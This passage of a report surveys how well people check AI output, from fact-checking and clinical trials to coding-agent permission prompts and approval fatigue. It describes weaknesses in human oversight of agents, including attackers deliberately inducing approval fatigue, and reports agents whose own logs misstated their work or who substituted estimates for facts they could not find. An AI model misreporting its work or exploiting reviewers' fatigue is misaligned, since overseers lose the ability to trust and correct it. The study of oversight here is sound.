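| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
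| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were good, and the best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference once the AI was handling the cases where its confidence was high. The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment rather than distrust of the AI's. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

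The case for human review is weaker with a newer model. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web search and got 86.4% of the statements right alone. If people responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, the best policy would give them 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and its advantage over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Requiring people to make every decision would reduce accuracy to 83.0%.

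The method maximises accuracy without accounting for people's time. Participants took about 47 seconds per statement. At that speed, human review takes about a quarter of an hour per additional correct answer with GPT-4o, and nearly half an hour with GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a product tag.

The cut-offs of 33% and 69% apply to amateurs checking trivia, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A company with expert reviewers would have to estimate *V*(*x*) from its own records of the AI's probabilities, the reviewers' decisions and the right answers. It would also have to keep checking a random sample of the automated cases to know whether the probabilities were still accurate.

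### When the worker decides how much to check

In many offices, the employee using an AI tool, rather than the company, decides what to give it and how carefully to read the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this as a choice by a rational worker, who weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing the task, checking the AI's answer and redoing the work if the check finds an error.

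In the worked example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure costs them 6 and 12, so the gap between success and failure is 14 units for the worker and 26 for the employer. The employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If the worker gives the AI a task that takes 2 units of effort by hand and doesn't check the result, the worker saves those 2 units but loses 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 from the 10-point drop in the chance of success, and ends up 0.6 better off. The employer saves 0.6 in effort but loses 26 × 0.1 = 2.6, and ends up 2 units worse off. This happens when failure costs the employer more than it costs the worker and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort, even if the worker is neither lazy nor wrong about the AI.

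The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. If giving the AI one task is worthwhile, so is giving it the next identical one, so the worker delegates either everything or nothing. A small difference in checking ability can change that choice. In the example, checking ability runs from 0 to 1, and a faster worker, who needs only 1.25 units of effort to do a task by hand, switches at about 0.25. Just below that level, the worker does everything by hand. Just above it, the worker gives every task to the AI and puts more than half of the maximum effort into checking, but catches only about 22% of its errors. The success rate falls from 75% to about 71%, even though the worker is slightly better at checking.

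A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and a worker who cannot spot its errors succeeds 75% of the time by hand, with 1 unit of effort per task. Before the improvement, delegating would have saved that unit but lost the equivalent of 1.4 units through the lower success rate, so the worker did the task by hand. Now the loss is 0.7, so the worker delegates, and the success rate on the task falls from 75% to 70%. An employer that counted finished tasks, or tested the AI separately, would see only an improvement.

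The numbers are illustrative, and the sudden switch depends partly on the assumption that every delegated task is worth the same. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switch is more gradual, but harmful delegation remains. Harmful delegation increases if workers overestimate the AI. Paying for checking that the employer can observe reduces it.

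There is little direct evidence for the model so far. Huang and colleagues fitted it to the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician was fully correct on 44.7% of the X-rays when working alone and 39.5% with the AI, which scored 36.8% by itself. Using the AI cut the average reading time from 173 seconds to 117. The fitted catch rate was only 9%, and under the fitted model this clinician should work without the AI. But the fall in accuracy amounts to two X-rays, so the example shows how to apply the model, not whether it is true. Still, the argument is a good reason for employers to measure how many errors their staff catch, instead of assuming that a person who could check the AI's work will do so.

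### Cheap work and scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that AI is lowering the cost of producing work much faster than people can lower the cost of checking it, so human checking will become the main limit on what AI is worth.

In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the true result to appear, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns in moments whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an experienced person can often foresee the result, though experienced people also charge more.

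A firm can safely automate a task if the AI does it for less than a person would and having a person check the work costs less than the check is worth. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that meet both conditions the "verifiable share". They place tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check in the "Runaway Risk Zone". They think AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. They expect the zone to grow as agents take on longer jobs, and add that automating junior work will reduce the future supply of experts.

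Their measure of the danger is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can be misleading because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both shares are 60% but only 40% of all tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero, even though 20% of tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check.

The argument is most convincing on incentives, as the cost rule shows. In the first example, a €4 check saved €6 because an error cost €500. If €300 of that loss falls on customers or the public, the check saves the firm only €2.40, less than it costs, so the firm will rationally skip it. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards unchecked deployment for this reason. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical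 debt that will eventually come due, and that the advice to firms is to scale automation only as fast as they can trust it.

The claim that checking will stay expensive is less well supported. The paper assumes this and does not measure what checking costs in different kinds of work.

### Where review is the bottleneck

Scientific publishing fits the argument quite well. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled, so the number of accepted reviews probably stayed about the same or rose slightly, but reviewing has not kept up with submissions. AI can't be the only cause, because at six ecology and evolution journals the share of invitations that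 led to a review had already fallen from 56% to 37% between 2003 and 2015.

AI has also made it harder to decide which papers deserve attention. Achim cites evidence that papers with more sophisticated writing used to be more likely to be published, but that among papers written with AI, they are less likely to be. In Achim's model, when research becomes easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones, editors waste more of their reviewers' time, and reviewers respond by offering less of it. Beyond a certain point, making research easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and may reduce it. If editors can see a paper's quality at once, however, making research easier to produce generally leads to more verified knowledge. Whether review becomes a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can sort the work with little effort before an expert reads it.

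People can check AI's work and still save time. In a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, 54% spent a quarter or less of the time saved on checking its output.

In the fact-checking experiment, better AI reduces the need for review. With GPT-5.6 Sol, people would see 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, so the same reviewers could handle more than three times as many statements in total. But they would fall behind if the number of statements grew by more than that. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues more generally that a lower error rate in AI output does not limit the amount of review if the volume keeps growing.

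Estimates of how fast the problem is growing are much less reliable. Mo calculates that the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. Mo assumes that the length of task an AI agent can complete will keep doubling every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays fixed. But we can't infer from task length how much work agents will produce or how long it will take to check. For example, a program that runs for a week may produce an answer that software can verify in a second.

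Many people therefore reply that checking is getting cheaper too. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) accepts that human capacity is fixed and concludes that AI should do more of the checking, for example by running a paper's code and repeating its experiments. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much this helps. If software can check a share *m* of the output, and people have time for a share *q* of the rest, the total share checked is

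*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

If software checks 20% of the output (*m* = 0.2) and people check half of the rest (*q* = 0.5), 60% is checked in total. If output doubles and the number of reviewers does not, *q* falls to 0.25 and the total falls to 40%. To get back to 60%, software would have to check about 47% of the output. That increase is realistic for code with good tests, but much less so for legal advice or business strategy. Using one AI to judge another is the obvious way to extend automated checking to such work, but the two may make the same mistakes.

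Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. Checking should keep getting easier where software can test the result, but people will still limit how much can be checked where the result takes years to appear or depends on expert judgment.

A deployer can calculate how many cases its system can handle before reviewers fall behind. If its reviewers have 160 hours a month and need five minutes per case, they can check 1,920 cases. If 13.9% of cases need a person, the system can handle about 13,800 cases a month, or fewer if the reviewers also spend time on random checks. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes enforcing such a limit by capping how much work enters review in each period, so that new work waits its turn. Without a cap, the reviewers will probably keep up by reading each case less carefully, and will then catch a smaller share of errors than the deployer's calculations assume.

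## Reviewing machine output and what reviewers catch

The calculations so far have assumed a catch rate, usually 60%. In experiments, reviewers have caught anything from about 20% to more than 80% of a machine's errors, depending on the kind of error and on what they saw before deciding.

### Forms of review

A partner who receives a brief from an AI agent can work out the argument before reading the draft, or start with the draft and look for faults. The partner can also rewrite one section from scratch, look up the citations or read the log of the agent's searches. If the agent has written code instead, a reviewer can run it.

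| Form of review | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | As much time as doing the work | Mistakes that person and machine share |
| Judging after seeing it | The time to read it | Plausible mistakes |
| Redoing a part | The time to do that part | Mistakes elsewhere |
| Checking the sources | One lookup per claim | Omissions, and bad reasoning from real sources |
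| Testing the result | Writing the test, then very little | Anything the test does not cover |
| Reading the record of steps | More time the longer the task | Steps that the record omits or misreports |

Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer takes the most work, because the reviewer does everything the machine was supposed to save them from doing, but it keeps the reviewer's opinion independent of the machine's. Suppose a person gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a system gets 95% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on a wrong answer in only 0.5% of cases and disagree in 14%, which someone then has to settle.

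Even the less demanding forms of review take a good deal of time. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research in which programmers using an AI assistant spent 22.4% of their session time verifying its suggestions.

### Catch rate against false alarms

A reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates this from skill by applying signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer rejects an output given the same evidence that something is wrong.

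Both can be calculated from the catch rate *H* and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, *F*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is response bias, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(2%) is −2.05. The clerk in the first invoice example caught 80% of the wrong entries and rejected 2% of the correct ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.9 and a *c* of about 0.6. A positive *c* means the clerk needs fairly strong evidence before rejecting an entry.

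The table shows the results if the clerk becomes more trusting or more suspicious while *d′* stays at 2.9. It uses the same 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and assumes that a missed error costs €500 and a false alarm €20.

| Clerk | Catch rate | Errors missed | False alarms | Entries judged correctly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 51% | 25 | 2 | 97.3% | €12,540 |
| As before | 80% | 10 | 19 | 97.1% | €5,380 |
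| Suspicious | 95% | 3 | 95 | 90.2% | €3,400 |

The trusting clerk has the highest accuracy but misses half the errors, while the suspicious clerk loses the company the least money despite having the lowest accuracy. How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out this calculation for people working with automated systems. At these costs, the best level of suspicion is close to the suspicious clerk's. But if the system improves until only 0.5% of entries are wrong, the same clerk should reject about 1.5% of correct entries and will then catch about 77% of errors. So a reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors as the system improves may be responding sensibly rather than paying less attention.

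Software reviewers show the same trade-off. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), different language models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 good changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most good changes.

A test that counts only the errors reviewers catch favours suspicion, and someone who rejects everything gets full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting how many of them the reviewer changes. Small tests also need a correction, because a reviewer may catch every error and *z*(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so a reviewer who catches all five errors scores 5.5/6, or 92%.

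A manager can change response bias with an instruction, but improving sensitivity takes knowledge, time or better evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people can notice signs of an error only if those signs are accessible, observable and timely. Even a very suspicious clerk cannot spot a wrong amount in an accounting entry without seeing the invoice.

In the largest recent experiment on this kind of checking, people caught some types of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, and the team scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught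 only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work made participants less inclined to reject figures, but no better at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. If missed errors do more harm than false alarms, it is better to let the reviewer reject an item with one click and have someone else correct it.

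Participants who disliked AI caught more errors and raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, though it may have been too small or too unlikely to be won to matter.

### Doctors with bad advice

Researchers first noticed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers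 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real system, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be but not how often it happens in a clinic.

Language models produce a similar effect, even in doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

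Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning of doctors with sound advice at 84.9% and that of doctors with flawed advice at 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who consulted ChatGPT, since only about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

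The trial had no group without AI, so the gap could be partly due to one group missing out on good advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

In practice most AI advice is right, and doctors who review it then become more accurate on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered, saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

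The doctors were moderately good at judging when to accept the AI's answer. They switched to it 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both figures depended heavily on the sources.

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
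| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor held firm | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the doctors' impressions of the sources were not randomly assigned. A doctor who was already unsure may have been more inclined to think a source supported the answer. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that doctors find it much harder to reject a wrong answer when it comes with a source that looks relevant.

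### Checking an agent that uses a computer

An AI agent may visit dozens of web pages before it answers, which leaves a reviewer more to check than a diagnosis that a doctor can take in at a glance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three user studies of how well people check such work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that displays an agent's plan, actions and screenshots and lets a person step in. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents, so most office workers would probably do no better.

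In the first study, people supervised the agent on three tasks at once. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items when only two were in the basket.

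The participants found the full record tedious, so the team designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another summarised the answer with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that the family would bring no guests. People then judged three finished tasks for each display, two wrong and one right.

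| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was tested with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still make mistakes in carrying it out.

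For the last study, the team combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could also search the web.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
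| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 15% faster with the new display, but the gain in accuracy was well within the range of chance. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole difference in accuracy came from false alarms, of which there were two with the original display and none with the new one. People who missed an error felt surer that nothing was wrong when they used the new display.

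One likely reason is that the new display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's own record showed as met, even when the record was wrong. Participants could also repeat the search in both conditions, which may have evened out the results. With 12 people, the study can't rule out a useful improvement, but it shows that faster review and more confident reviewers are poor evidence of one.

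### Reviews of AI-written code

Public records show how developers' reviews of AI agents' code change as they get used to it. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), experienced reviewers came to approve more of the code, and their average number of comments fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a steady rate wrote no less than before. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a gradual rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6%, among 400 repeat reviewers. About half of them became more approving and 28% became less so. The wording of their comments hardly changed on any of four measures.

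The researchers interpret the fall in comments as a sign of less inspection. That is plausible, but neither set of figures shows how many approved changes were faulty, so the agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. Ordinary code review was also not very thorough to begin with. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of proposed changes received no comments and, by another measure, 18% were approved with little more than "looks good to me".

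Some developers prefer to review an agent's plan before the agent writes any code. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or let them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect or undo the result later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Reviewing a plan lightly is reasonable if the later review happens, but it makes the approved plan a poor record of what anyone checked.

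### Why explanations raise acceptance

An explanation helps a reviewer find errors only if wrong answers come with worse explanations than right ones. Language models can write a fluent justification for a right or a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to 82%. A reviewer who treats a convincing explanation as proof will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

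Experiments generally fit this account. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm. A long explanation can also take the place of checking, because it gives the reader the impression that someone has already done the work, as with the agent whose process looked reasonable. Automated reviewers can react the other way. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most susceptible language model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came without a description of how they had been checked, and 96% when they came with the most detailed description.

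Sources are more useful than explanations because the reader can compare them with the claim. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated it thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. The doctors were therefore right to pay attention to the sources, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source only seemed to support a wrong one.

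### Changes that have helped

Listing the agent's assumptions is one of the better-supported changes, though the evidence is still thin. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists and sometimes used them to find errors, and the display built around them had the highest catch rate of the three short displays. A person can judge an assumption such as "the family lives outside the state" at once, without reading the log. Felder and colleagues tested a similar idea with 16 developers. Their tool, WAYPOINT, displays a coding agent's assumptions and decisions as separate items that the developer can challenge or edit. Developers using WAYPOINT made more of their changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer to how the plan was presented, than with the standard planning modes of Claude Code and Codex. They also felt more in control and took longer. The experiment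 measured how they reviewed the plans, not how many planted errors they caught.

Making output easier to check also seems to help, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is hard to verify. But the dermatology results suggest that a reviewer who sees the relevant contract clause beside a claim still has to judge whether the clause proves the claim or only concerns the same subject.

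Recording a first judgment before seeing the machine's answer gives the reviewer a position to defend. This is not enough alone, because Chanda's doctors did it and still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. The stronger argument for recording a judgment is that the organisation can use it even if the reviewer later gives in. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgments can improve on giving people the AI's advice. If the dermatologists' employer had sent every disagreement to another doctor, that doctor would have seen all 48 cases in which the first doctor was right and the AI was wrong. This would have required a second opinion on roughly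 a third of all decisions.

Warnings about particular cases have the best experimental support so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light probably did more, because a general accuracy figure is the same for good advice and bad. However, the traffic light depends on the other models not making the same mistake.

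### When people with AI beat the better of the two

A person and a machine working together usually do no better than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with an interval of −0.39 to −0.07).

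The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both outcomes in experiments with the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
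| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. This makes review less dependable as a permanent safeguard, because as the system improves, reviewers outperform it on fewer tasks.

Combining people with AI reduced performance on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and most review is essentially this kind of task. Performance improved on tasks where people created something (*g* = 0.19), but there were too few experiments to distinguish this gain from zero. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

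Nearly all of those experiments predate today's language models, but newer work has found much the same. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 420 papers, and AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers ran only small checks of the agents' work.

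Individual trials fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that the AI was right in about 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who used it.

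The update differs from the earlier analysis on two points. Explanations are now associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This could be because they make people accept all advice more readily, which raises the average score when the advice is mostly right. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work this way, too few to show an effect. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, so the second is a reason to try dividing the work but doesn't prove that it will help.

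A deployer can score the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same sample to find out which does best. The scores should weight each error by the harm it causes. If the system alone does best, the reviewer should probably handle the cases or parts of the task where people still do better, instead of judging every output.

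## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

In most of the experiments described so far, between an eighth and two thirds of the machine's answers were wrong. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare.

### Older research on rare signals

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s, after the air force noticed that radar operators missed signals late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move in equal steps around a blank dial and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped a double step. In a two-hour watch, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

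In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that factory engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, a task people do badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The more an agent does by itself, the less its user knows about the state of the work, and the less prepared the user is to step in.

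Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, but rarity also matters when a reviewer can look at an invoice for as long as necessary. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When they reduced the share of images that contained one from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so training does not remove it. Their targets are also very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

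Most researchers attribute these misses mainly to response bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people could still tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. They usually raised fewer false alarms too. People may also stop searching sooner. This can be a sensible response to rarer errors, but not if reviewers ignore how much harm each error does.

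*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people miss rare targets mainly because they stop thinking about the task. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A break should help a reviewer whose mind has wandered, but it probably won't change the expectations of a reviewer who has learned that nearly everything is fine.

Feedback can make reviewers more likely to miss rare errors. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report a target when told after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

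### A dangerous command among safe ones

An AI agent that asks permission for every step creates similar conditions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider this a core weakness of asking for approval of each action. It adds that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose.

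Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval before running most commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

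The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% interval roughly 12% to 16%). They caught it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for the clerk in the first invoice example. After 50 prompts it would be about 0.2, only slightly better than rejecting commands at random.

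The experiment has clear limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because people who approve commands quickly get through more of them, and so made up more of the group still clicking after 50 prompts. Anthropic was also studying its own product and had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% catch rate may therefore not apply elsewhere, but reviewers who caught three times as many would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

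Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier article. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

The contrast suggests that attention depends heavily on what people have to approve. Users see plans far less often than commands, and they usually have an opinion about a plan because it concerns what they want done. A request to approve a command may be one of hundreds in a day, and it interrupts other work. But people probably reject many plans because they would prefer a different approach, not because they have found a danger. The 39% is therefore good evidence that many users read plans, but weak evidence of how many dangerous plans they would catch.

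### Why paying for accuracy stops working

An employer usually can't see how much effort a reviewer puts into checking, but can pay the reviewer for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version and illustrates it with a simple model.

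In the model, the AI gets a share *p* of tasks wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and corrects that share of the AI's errors. Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each additional bit costs more than the last. The employer pays a reward *R* for every task that ends up correct.

The final answer is correct with probability 1 − *p* + *pe*, so an extra unit of effort earns the reviewer *pR*. It costs *e*, the slope of *e*²/2. A reviewer who cares only about pay and effort stops where the two are equal:

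*e* = *p* × *R*

To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to pay 0.5/*p* per correct answer.

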